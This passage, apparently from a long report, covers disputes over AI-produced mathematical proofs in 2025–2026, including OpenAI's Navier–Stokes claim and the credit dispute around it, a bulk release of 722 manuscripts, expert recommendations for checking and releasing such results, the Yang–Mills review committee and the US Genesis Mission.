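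Google DeepMind's model had earned the same score, and the Olympiad's graders had certified it. Google had delayed its announcement over the weekend out of respect for the students, according to one of its researchers in Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). On the Monday the organisers let the cooperating companies publish, and Google did so immediately. Harmonic, a smaller AI company, planned to wait until 28 July, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (2025).

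The two sides disagree about what OpenAI had promised. Its researcher Noam Brown, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said that an Olympiad board member had asked the company to wait until the award ceremony was over, and that it had done so. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, gives a second-hand account from a coordinator, who claimed that OpenAI announced before the closing ceremony and that the judges thought this "rude and inappropriate". Neither version casts doubt on the score. But Google had the more independent check, because its graders worked for the Olympiad, while OpenAI cited graders from outside the contest. OpenAI's early post led Google to announce a week sooner, but it did not affect how either company's answers were graded.

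In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, overstated what the company's model GPT-5 had done with problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which of these problems are still open. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Weil turned this into a claim that the model had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems.

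Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that contained one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied "This is embarrassing" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. Lean could not have caught this mistake, which was about who had solved the problems, not whether the proofs were correct. Bloom could because he kept the list of problems, and a rival company had good reason to draw attention to his correction.

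### What OpenAI proved in September 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. One is whether the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid which starts at rest, under a smooth outside force and with finite energy throughout, can reach infinite speed in finite time. The Clay Institute's official wording allows such a force but most experts leave it out, so some may think OpenAI used a loophole, as Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains.

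The idea of using the force came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they built an infinite sequence of flows, none of which breaks down, and combined them into one that does. Each flow needs only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, much as infinitely many smooth waves can add up to a jagged curve. The official problem requires a smooth force, which they had not managed to produce.

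### From the first rumour to the announcement

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of OpenAI's rival Anthropic spent about a year trying to finish this work with the help of both companies' models. They describe it as a personal collaboration outside their jobs. On 15 August they obtained a proof for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction and are a step towards Navier–Stokes. They verified it in Lean on 22 August. Buckmaster called the first version, which a language model had written, the most horrendous proof he had ever read, and the pair began making it readable.

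On Tuesday 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set a new internal model, in training since 28 August, to work on all the problems that were still open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," Brown said, as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). For Navier–Stokes, they gave some groups of AI agents the versions that require proving the equations always behave well, and other groups the versions that require proving they can fail.

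On Thursday 3 September, Buckmaster emailed a mathematician at OpenAI to say that the rumour was probably about him and that he and Alpöge would soon post their work. He did not mention any equation or method in the email, which he later published. The mathematician replied that any details would help "to avoid competing here" and offered computing power. On Friday, OpenAI asked to meet that day, and Buckmaster suggested the following week.

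Meanwhile, nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents had solved a version of the Euler problem with no outside force in about 50 hours. That is generally the stronger result, since a force of zero is also a smooth force. If these agents started with the rest, they finished on Thursday or Friday. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once.

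The agents found the Navier–Stokes proof on Saturday 5 September, 88 hours after the start. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 17 more hours to write it in Lean and check it. On Sunday Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics group, texted Alpöge that "all the academic accolades" would go to him and Buckmaster. OpenAI still believed that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster told Bubeck in two calls that afternoon that he and Alpöge had solved only Euler.

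Buckmaster turned down two offers on those calls. Under one, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes proof the next day. Under the other, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting that proof and acknowledging the model.

At 11:58 p.m. on Monday 7 September, Buckmaster posted three results and a statement about what had happened. OpenAI announced its own proof the next day. The technology news site TNW reported that OpenAI first described the result on a press call, before publishing the proof. OpenAI then released a written proof and the Lean version. The releases came in the order that OpenAI had proposed on Sunday, but without an agreed account of who had done what.

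### What each side alleges and admits

No independent body has examined the private calls and messages. The table compares Buckmaster's account with what OpenAI's staff have written, including the denials in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

| Question | What Buckmaster alleges | What OpenAI admits or denies | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
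| Did the pair's work steer OpenAI? | OpenAI started after hearing about it, and almost nobody else was trying the forced version. | Rumours prompted the effort, but nobody at OpenAI saw the pair's work before its release. | What OpenAI's staff had heard about the method |
| Did the model learn from the pair's drafts? | They kept their drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He asked about training and got no answer. | Nobody looked up their data, but OpenAI "cannot rule out" that data stripped of names helped improve its models. | Which products and plans the pair used, and whether those terms allowed training |
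| How much did people contribute? | Bubeck claimed "very little human input", but a whole team had worked on the problem. | The team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. | How far the staff's instructions shaped the proof |
| Did Bubeck try to exclude Alpöge? | Bubeck said twice that he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. | Bubeck denies asking to remove him from his own work. | The callers' exact words |

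Buckmaster doubted that a model given only the problem statement would choose the forced version within a few days. But the official problem includes that version, and OpenAI tried every version at once. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI stresses that its proofs "differ significantly" from the pair's, while Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. The published papers could explain the similarity without a leak.

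OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company made the attempt after online rumours that Anthropic's models had proved a Millennium Prize problem. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he wrote, according to TNW. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, news that a rival was close made the other side hurry, although in this case the news was wrong.

The question about training data is harder to settle. The pair had their Euler breakthrough about two weeks before OpenAI began training the new model, so the dates do not rule out a connection. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default and that people with personal accounts can opt out. Buckmaster paid OpenAI from his research funds, but that does not show which terms applied to him.

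TNW suggests that OpenAI could help by releasing the agents' logs. The logs for Navier–Stokes alone contain about 130 billion tokens (fragments of words). One person would need more than 700 years to read them, but software could search them. The logs might show whether the pair's text ever appeared in the agents' input, but not what the model had learned in training, so an outside check would also need access to the training data.

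The dispute over human input is partly about what counts as input. OpenAI's staff may have added no mathematics, but they picked the problems, moved agents between them and passed useful ideas from one group to another.

The two accounts also overlap on authorship. Bubeck admits saying "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee", but says he was talking about a rewrite of OpenAI's own proof. He also says the pair had used Anthropic's internal models, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck has apologised for this and says he withdrew the words immediately. Altman wrote that Bubeck had acted with "integrity and generosity throughout".

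### What the hurry changed

Even under pressure, Buckmaster and Alpöge formally verified the proofs they released. They believed they had also proved a breakdown for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but left it out of Monday's release because Lean had not finished verifying it.

They gave up readability. Buckmaster wrote that the Euler paper "can only be described as AI slop. I am sorry for this." He had hoped to spend weeks on it. The pair could have protected their priority in August by publishing only the Lean file, but they chose not to because they wanted people to read a mathematical argument first. Their attempt to make the proof understandable left time for rumours to spread. The loss of readability is probably temporary, since they or others can still write a better paper.

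The race did more damage to how credit was shared, although it produced no dispute about the order of the main results. OpenAI recognised the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and said it would not claim the million-dollar prize for Navier–Stokes. But OpenAI named only Buckmaster and Alpöge when it described other people's concurrent work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa said, adding that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

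Mills argues that the dispute raises the question of whether scientists can safely use a laboratory's tools for unpublished work when that laboratory may also compete with them. OpenAI said its Navier–Stokes effort cost millions of dollars, far more than most university mathematicians could spend. If mathematicians respond by keeping drafts away from AI tools, or by sharing less with colleagues who might talk, mathematics will become more secretive before publication. No survey has yet measured whether they are doing so. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), published two days after OpenAI's proof, raised questions about credit and open access to research tools.

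The race also had benefits. OpenAI answered a question that had been open for about 90 years, and its Euler proof reached a related result by a different method from the pair's. Hill and Stein found that beaten teams in structural biology often unintentionally confirm the winner's result, and something similar happened here within a day.

### The medallists' declaration and the replies

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians are "severely misaligned". They argued that a famous problem is useful mainly as a test of understanding. When a person solves one, other mathematicians spend years discussing and simplifying the proof until students can learn it. Companies want the solution as evidence of a model's ability, and often announce it too quickly to explain the method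 or cite earlier work. The signatories feared that a large number of results without understanding could "destroy fertile ground", since nobody would develop the ideas further.

The declaration was itself written in a hurry. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, regretted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that they had not had time to consult as widely as the drafters of the earlier Leiden declaration on AI in mathematics. Tao had long been optimistic about AI and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video months before, as Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. The medallists asked companies and society to act urgently but proposed no specific rules, such as a minimum period between telling outside experts about a proof and announcing it.

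Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, agreed that mathematics was in crisis but did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objected to the claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Some mathematicians seek understanding mainly to solve problems, while others solve problems mainly to gain understanding. He thought mathematics had benefited from having both, and did not want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament was wrong. He also feared that the community might become bitterly divided.

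Gowers disclosed that OpenAI gives him early access to some models and free use of its best ones, but has never paid him. His own research group had been trying to teach computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models have removed one of the main reasons for that work. He accepts the medallists' point that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but the attempt helped him understand sequences much better when he met them in class. Gowers and Martin Hairer, one of the signatories, both joined an independent group that advises AI companies on mathematics.

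Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed more strongly. In his reply, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he accepted that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that standards of understanding change. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He therefore sees a machine-checked proof as another tool to build on. He added that finding longitude once took enormous effort, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it.

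Nguyen's argument is strongest for theorems that people only want to use. A sailor can rely on a satellite without knowing how it works, but a mathematician who wants to adapt a proof to a new problem has to understand why it works. He also says little about rushed announcements or missing citations, which mathematicians could object to even if they agreed with his view of understanding. His employer competes in the same race, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

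In a separate reply on the same site, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, made a point that was more awkward for the signatories. Universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers, so he found it strange to blame machines for being good at it. If the number of proved theorems is a poor measure of value, he argued, the medallists should have used their standing to change how their institutions reward people. His argument fits Merton's account of priority, in which the pressure to be first comes from the institution of science. That pressure existed long before AI companies joined in.

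### Companies and individuals

The race continued after the declaration. On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026).

There is no sign that national pressure caused the Navier–Stokes dispute. Altman and Bubeck attributed OpenAI's effort to rumours about Anthropic and the new model's rapid improvement, and neither mentioned a government or a foreign rival. OpenAI, Anthropic and Buckmaster's university are all American. The medallists addressed their complaint to companies and society. The closest thing to a national element is that two American groups finished a programme that mathematicians in Spain had started, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa did not describe this as a loss for Spain. The calculus dispute became national because mathematicians on both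 sides chose to treat it as a national matter, which those involved in the Navier–Stokes dispute have not done so far.

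## How outside experts check AI proofs released in bulk

The Navier–Stokes dispute involved a few proofs that specialists were eager to read. Four weeks later OpenAI published hundreds at once, many on problems that few people work on. Mathematicians and physicists had been trying ways to check AI proofs since the start of 2026. The first attempts were small, and the experts could prepare for them.

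### Checks arranged beforehand

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians posted First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own research. They had answered the questions but not published the answers, and they kept them encrypted for about a week. A model therefore could not find solutions in the literature, the way GPT-5 had with Erdős's problems the previous autumn. At least one person also knew a correct proof for each question and could judge other proofs of it.

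OpenAI attempted all ten problems. Its staff described the work as a fast sprint and admitted that for some problems they had chosen the best of several attempts themselves. They also had the model and ChatGPT exchange drafts to verify and polish them. They first thought six of the proofs were probably correct, but changed their minds about one after reading the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis. They learned of the error quickly because people who knew the answer were waiting to read the proof. Six proofs are too few to estimate an error rate.

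In May, outside mathematicians examined a proof by an OpenAI model before the company announced it. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than *n*, and the model disproved this. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* dates the result to 20 May.

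By August OpenAI was relying more on Lean, and formal proofs had largely taken over the checking that outside readers did in May. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal OpenAI model, each with a formal proof. People wrote the manuscripts with the same model's help. One result concerned a question that Henry Yuen, who works on quantum computing, had left open in 2016. It asks how quickly players' chance of winning falls when they play many copies of a game at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen says he received a write-up a couple of days before the release but had been too busy to read it. He presumed that the proof was correct and mentioned that there was supposedly a Lean version.

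### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the groups as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems attempted. Even if all 372 groups count as successes, the success rate was about 9 percent, compared with the 45 percent OpenAI had reported in an earlier announcement.

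OpenAI had formalised the main result of 300 of 719 manuscripts, about 42 percent, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), published on 9 October. The total had fallen from 722 because the company had removed three papers over a sign error, the kind of mistake that Lean catches. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share of results released with formal proofs at about a third. OpenAI kept adding formal proofs after the release, which may explain part of the difference. By 10 October it had repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues consider this normal in frontier mathematics. Most of the manuscripts had probably not yet had a careful reader.

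Two of the results show how much the difficulty of checking can vary. One concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the nontrivial zeros on the line where the real part is 1/2. In October, six weeks before Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The written proof is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is only nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's shared library. A number theorist can read those nine lines in a few minutes and rely on Lean to check the proof.

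The other result is about equations such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of this general kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The model extended this to solutions in fractions. Its 62-page proof depends on two other results from the same release, which no outsider had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. Anyone who builds on the proof takes on what Celik and Al-Hashimi call verification debt.

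Readers would need roughly 84,000 hours to check the 419 manuscripts released without a formal proof, assuming 200 hours each, the figure in the earlier example from You and colleagues. That is a year's full-time work for about 47 mathematicians. By comparison, OpenAI's model produced the average result using computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

The writing made the proofs harder to check. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted Melissa Lee of Monash University, whose senior colleague had tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin".

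The Association for Human Mathematics rejected the whole release. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power," urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, thought this complaint was absurd, and imagined G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught mathematician Ramanujan who had requested his identities. But in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson also wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better. He expects that if people understood the new ideas in all 372 results, they would find many uses for them, including some practical ones.

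The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argued in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI's report would never pass peer review because it didn't explain the procedure, the model's design or the failure rate. He was partly wrong about the failure rate, since OpenAI did give the number of problems attempted. He was right about the rest, and those omissions matter to anyone who wants to know how far such abilities extend beyond mathematics. They matter less for whether a particular theorem is true, because a proof can be checked without knowing where it came from.

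### The advisory group's recommendations

A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) published detailed advice on how to do it. The group is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and has nine members, including Gowers, Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, and they agreed with the company to form an independent group instead. The group has no power over any company, and its members are unpaid, according to AGMAI.

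AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends the usual routine of a preprint, a journal submission and talks for results that a mathematician fully understands. The table lists its recommendations for results that nobody understands yet. The table's second column draws mainly on OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and on Leech and colleagues. When AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, more than 600 people replied, and a clear plurality supported AGMAI's advice.

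| Recommendation | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Refused, saying that such tests help it develop tools for science |
| Search the literature and cite earlier ideas, even those the model found for itself | Set up a procedure for citations and promised better ones in future |
| Write each proof as a conventional, readable paper | Partly done, with a promise to improve the exposition |
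| Use a permanent repository that no AI company controls | Not done. It used its own page on the code-sharing site GitHub and was looking for alternatives |
| For each result, publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | Gave prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and the average computing used |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state clearly what remains | About 42 percent formalised |
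| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Gave the number attempted |
| Pay for work on understanding the results, with established nonprofits deciding who gets the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI had only a week to respond, which was enough time to publish prompts and choose another repository but probably not to formalise several hundred more proofs. It also said it had consulted the group while preparing the release, so it may already have heard some of the advice.

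Reporting failures makes a result easier to interpret. Without the 4,000 figure, readers would know that the model had solved some famous problems but not that it usually failed. The prompts show how much people contributed, which was a central point of dispute over Navier–Stokes. Because prompts are available for only ten results, outsiders cannot tell how much people contributed to the others.

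A repository run by another organisation would keep a record that the company couldn't alter. OpenAI logged its withdrawals and repairs in public, so the practical difference has been small so far. It would be larger if a company wanted to remove an embarrassing paper quietly. The funding recommendation also separates paying for workshops from selecting them, since a company that did both could steer attention towards its favourite results. OpenAI didn't say who would select the workshops.

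The group restated the norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument, have verified it and take responsibility for it. It then made a large concession by drawing up rules for papers that don't meet this norm. It would prefer that companies not produce such papers at all, but thought existing ones should come out as soon as possible.

### What a statement check involves

People still have to check that the statement proved in Lean matches the original problem. The research group Epoch AI trusts a proof that passes Lean's checks only if "the problem statement is formalized correctly".

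Claims that something exists are especially easy to get wrong. Suppose that someone announces a program that can sort any list of numbers, and offers this as the proof:

```
theorem sorter : ∃ f : List Nat → List Nat,
    ∀ l, (f l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  ⟨fun _ => [], fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil⟩
```

The first two lines state that there is a function *f* that turns every list *l* into a list in increasing order. Lean accepts the proof, but the function in the last line returns an empty list for every input, and an empty list counts as being in order. The theorem is therefore true even though the announcement is false. A checker would also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, a condition that a real sorting program meets and the empty-list function fails.

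A checker also needs to read the definitions, which can mislead as Lean's subtraction does, and make sure that the statement does not assume what it is supposed to prove. The advisory group asked companies to supply a challenge file containing the statement to be proved. A tool called comparator confirms that the proof establishes exactly that statement and adds no unapproved assumptions. An expert then has to read only the challenge file and the definitions it uses to judge whether the file describes the right problem, which no program can do.

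### The Yang–Mills committee

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and changed its procedure again. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results. The shepherds advised a different way of releasing each one. OpenAI published its proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem in harmonic analysis (the mathematics of waves), together with a Lean version. It gave the material for the physics result to a committee.

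The physics result concerns a type of theory that Yang and Mills wrote down in 1954, as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains. Physicists base their account of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, on the quantum version. They had used it for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. OpenAI's model proved this for the pure theory, which includes the carriers of the force but not the matter they act on. This is half of a Millennium Prize Problem, and the other half is to show that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero.

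The Nobel laureate David Gross chaired the five-member Yang–Mills committee. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had worked with Witten to write the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, so he was unusually well qualified to judge whether a theorem matched it. The material arrived unsolicited, and the members decided to check it before letting anyone else see it. They wanted to know whether the result was right and gave fair credit, whereas physicists who held back papers on fission in 1940 did so to consider whether a result would help an enemy.

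In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said on 3 November that they were concentrating on the Lean proof. They were comparing its definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and comparing the formal version with the written one. They hoped to release the Lean proof the following week and promised a full day's notice before releasing anything.

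By 25 November the committee had finished with the first submission. The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. Like the sorting example, the theorem was a claim that something exists. Some simple quantum theories, in which particles never interact, satisfy very general mathematical requirements, so a theorem about Yang–Mills needs conditions that single it out. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the object that OpenAI's model had built passed them.

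The committee also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on. Lean cannot detect this, because a proof can be complete without recording who thought of each step first.

Douglas and colleagues saw these two shortcomings as a reason for a short, fixed hold before release, so that a result could appear with an account of what it does and does not establish. They compared this to arXiv's practice of holding papers for a few days while moderators look at them. But they accepted that a group should not set the policy it applies, and that physicists had not yet discussed the matter openly. They thought a professional society should host that discussion, and they would not delay releases before it took place. On the same day they published all of OpenAI's remaining material, marked as unassessed, along with the problems they already knew about.

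I agree with the committee that a check is valuable, but with its critics about the delay. The weak theorem might well have misled readers, who could reasonably have assumed that a proof Lean accepts needs no further checking. But other experts could have found the same gap, perhaps sooner, if they had seen the file.

The hold also delayed the proof's release but not its announcement, so OpenAI had the publicity for about a month before outsiders could see all of its material. A hold would do less harm if the company announced nothing until the hold was over.

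The committee also has limited capacity and cannot promise to review all the work that other people have sent it on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory as one subproblem within a larger result, which covers quarks and extensions of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

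The third result of 26 October went to computer scientists. It concerns 3-SAT, a problem in which a solver receives a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, and must decide whether any set of answers satisfies them all. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ possible sets of answers. Known algorithms can avoid trying them all, but their running time still grows exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that every algorithm has this limitation, needing at least about 2^(δ*n*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero.

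*OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models produced a proof that the hypothesis is false. This does not make 3-SAT easy, because an algorithm that took 2^(*n*/log *n*) steps would refute the hypothesis and still be far too slow for large puzzles. But for nearly 30 years computer scientists have shown that various problems have no fast solution if the hypothesis holds. Those theorems remain valid, but if the hypothesis is false, they no longer rule out fast solutions.

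Independent researchers were examining the disproof by 27 October, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). Open examination suits this result because many specialists have a reason to look for a mistake. Running the algorithm might not help them much, since an improvement of this kind may appear only on inputs too large for any computer to handle. They have to follow the argument, or check that the statement proved in a formal version matches the claim.

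### Stricter checks on fewer things

Where a formal proof exists, Lean checks the steps more strictly than referees do. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which Nguyen had used as an example of mathematics nobody fully digests. Quanta Magazine reports that the company found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers that referees had presumably passed. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument grew to more than 500 pages, and a formal version confirmed it only in November 2026.

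Formalising is also getting much faster. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. If this continues, the 58 percent of OpenAI's manuscripts that lacked formal proofs may soon have them. But faster formalisation isn't always accurate. The formal versions of 26 textbooks that Meta presented in May were full of errors.

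Statement checks have not sped up in the same way. The Yang–Mills committee took up to a month to check the statement of one theorem. At a month each, one committee would need 31 years to check the 372 groups of results released in October, although most of those results have much simpler statements. Checking for missing credit requires an expert who knows the literature, and understanding a proof takes even longer.

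Checking has therefore improved in one way and weakened in another since May. The steps of a proof now get a stricter test that anyone can repeat, but outside readers have gone from examining a proof before its announcement to receiving hundreds afterwards. That change may not last, since OpenAI altered its procedure twice in October alone and the physicists changed theirs within a month. The norm that authors understand their papers looks more likely to disappear, because companies can now produce correct proofs without an author who understands them.

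National pressure played no visible part in any of this. OpenAI chose the problems and the dates, and the pressure to publish came partly from mathematicians, who wanted to see results the company had already announced. The advisory group's members work in France, Britain, Switzerland and the United States, and its advice is available to any AI company. The Yang–Mills committee likewise wanted a policy it could apply to anyone, which would include a government laboratory.

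## National competition over AI: science programmes, safety tests and secrecy

Competition with other countries is the official reason for the Genesis Mission. President Trump's order of 24 November 2025, printed in the Federal Register, compares the programme to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. At the launch, Energy Secretary Chris Wright also compared it to the Apollo missions, according to the Department of Energy. The department's current Genesis web page refers to a "global SI race", using its new name for AI, Super Intelligence.

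The order pushes all of federal science to go faster, whether or not anyone abroad is close. It names no rival country and no particular discovery that Americans must make first, so it did not start a priority race.

### Deadlines and targets

Trump gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges of national importance and 120 days to choose the first datasets and AI models. By day 240 the secretary had to review which federal laboratories could let AI direct robots in experiments, and by day 270 he had to try to demonstrate a working platform. The platform connects supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

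Darío Gil, the under secretary of energy who directs the mission, also wants quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028 and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) quote his promise to act with "an urgency that will feel deeply uncomfortable". In them, Argonne invites scientists to think of a ten-year problem they could solve in two, with robotic laboratories running day and night.

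The main goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which means growth of about 7 percent a year. The order requires an annual report on scientific advances, publications and prototypes, but the report doesn't have to cover errors or failed replications. If officials measured progress by counting papers, scientists could reach the goal without a matching increase in knowledge.

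### What the programme requires of scientists

The order does not mention peer review, replication or safety testing. Its safeguards mostly concern security, such as vetting users, protecting classified data and controlling exports. An order that sets up a programme doesn't need to repeat existing rules, and this one leaves existing law in force, so the omissions are not a strong reason for alarm.

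The Department of Energy issued the first large Genesis call for applications in March 2026, offering about $294 million. The call accepted only research whose results could be published in scholarly literature. Experts had to review the applications, and officials could favour teams that were committed to sharing their results. These terms are far more open than those of the Manhattan Project. The department also asked for AI tools that guarantee numerical correctness and for evidence of how teams would validate their claims, so some Genesis money pays for better checking.

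This openness has exceptions. The department's sample contracts, available through Grantable's *The Genesis Mission*, offer either "open" or "proprietary" terms for a team's data. Eight of the first 26 challenges belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons. Much of that work involves classified information, so outsiders will not be able to check it. *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research*, a briefing by the British think tank BISI, also criticises the order for lacking public rules on who can use the data and when a model built from it becomes secret.

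Reviewers had little time. Small teams could apply from 17 March to 28 April, and the department wanted work to begin by 1 July, about nine weeks after the deadline. More than 5,000 submissions arrived, so three reviews of each would have meant about 15,000 reviews in those nine weeks. Most winning teams get nine months of funding and can ask for up to three more months to finish experiments. They must show progress after six months, and only a small fraction will move on to a three-year award. This gives teams a strong reason to produce an impressive early result and little reason to repeat it, though the six-month review is a check.

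The sample contract also combines pressure to meet deadlines with safety protections. The department pays some teams only when they complete a milestone, and it can end the contract if they miss the deadline. But a national laboratory can order a team to stop work there if the team breaks safety rules.

Automated laboratories will test the programme's standards. Four national laboratories are building a shared network for AI-guided biology experiments, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026). The United States and Japan have begun a $1 billion research effort whose first project is also on automated laboratories, the Potomac Officers Club reports. The Department of Energy expects automation to make experiments easier to repeat. It probably will, but robots can also repeat mistakes consistently. The A-Lab, at the department's laboratory in Berkeley, claimed to have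 made new materials, but outside chemists rejected those claims.

In biology, a successful experiment could also help someone cause harm. Lawyers at LawAI, a research institute, saw the order as a chance to modernise oversight of such research. The March call applies a screening requirement for synthetic genetic material, which helps keep dangerous sequences from people who would misuse them.

Scientists may also find it hard to repeat one another's work if it depends on AI models that only the developer can run. Duraisamy (2026), in *Some insights from the Genesis Mission University Summit 02/18*, called this an immediate crisis for American science, because the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, all came from China. A laboratory that avoids Chinese models for security reasons may have to use a closed American one. If the company then changes or withdraws the model,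 other scientists can no longer rerun the study. National rivalry could therefore make research harder to verify even if nobody is rushing.

### Progress after a year

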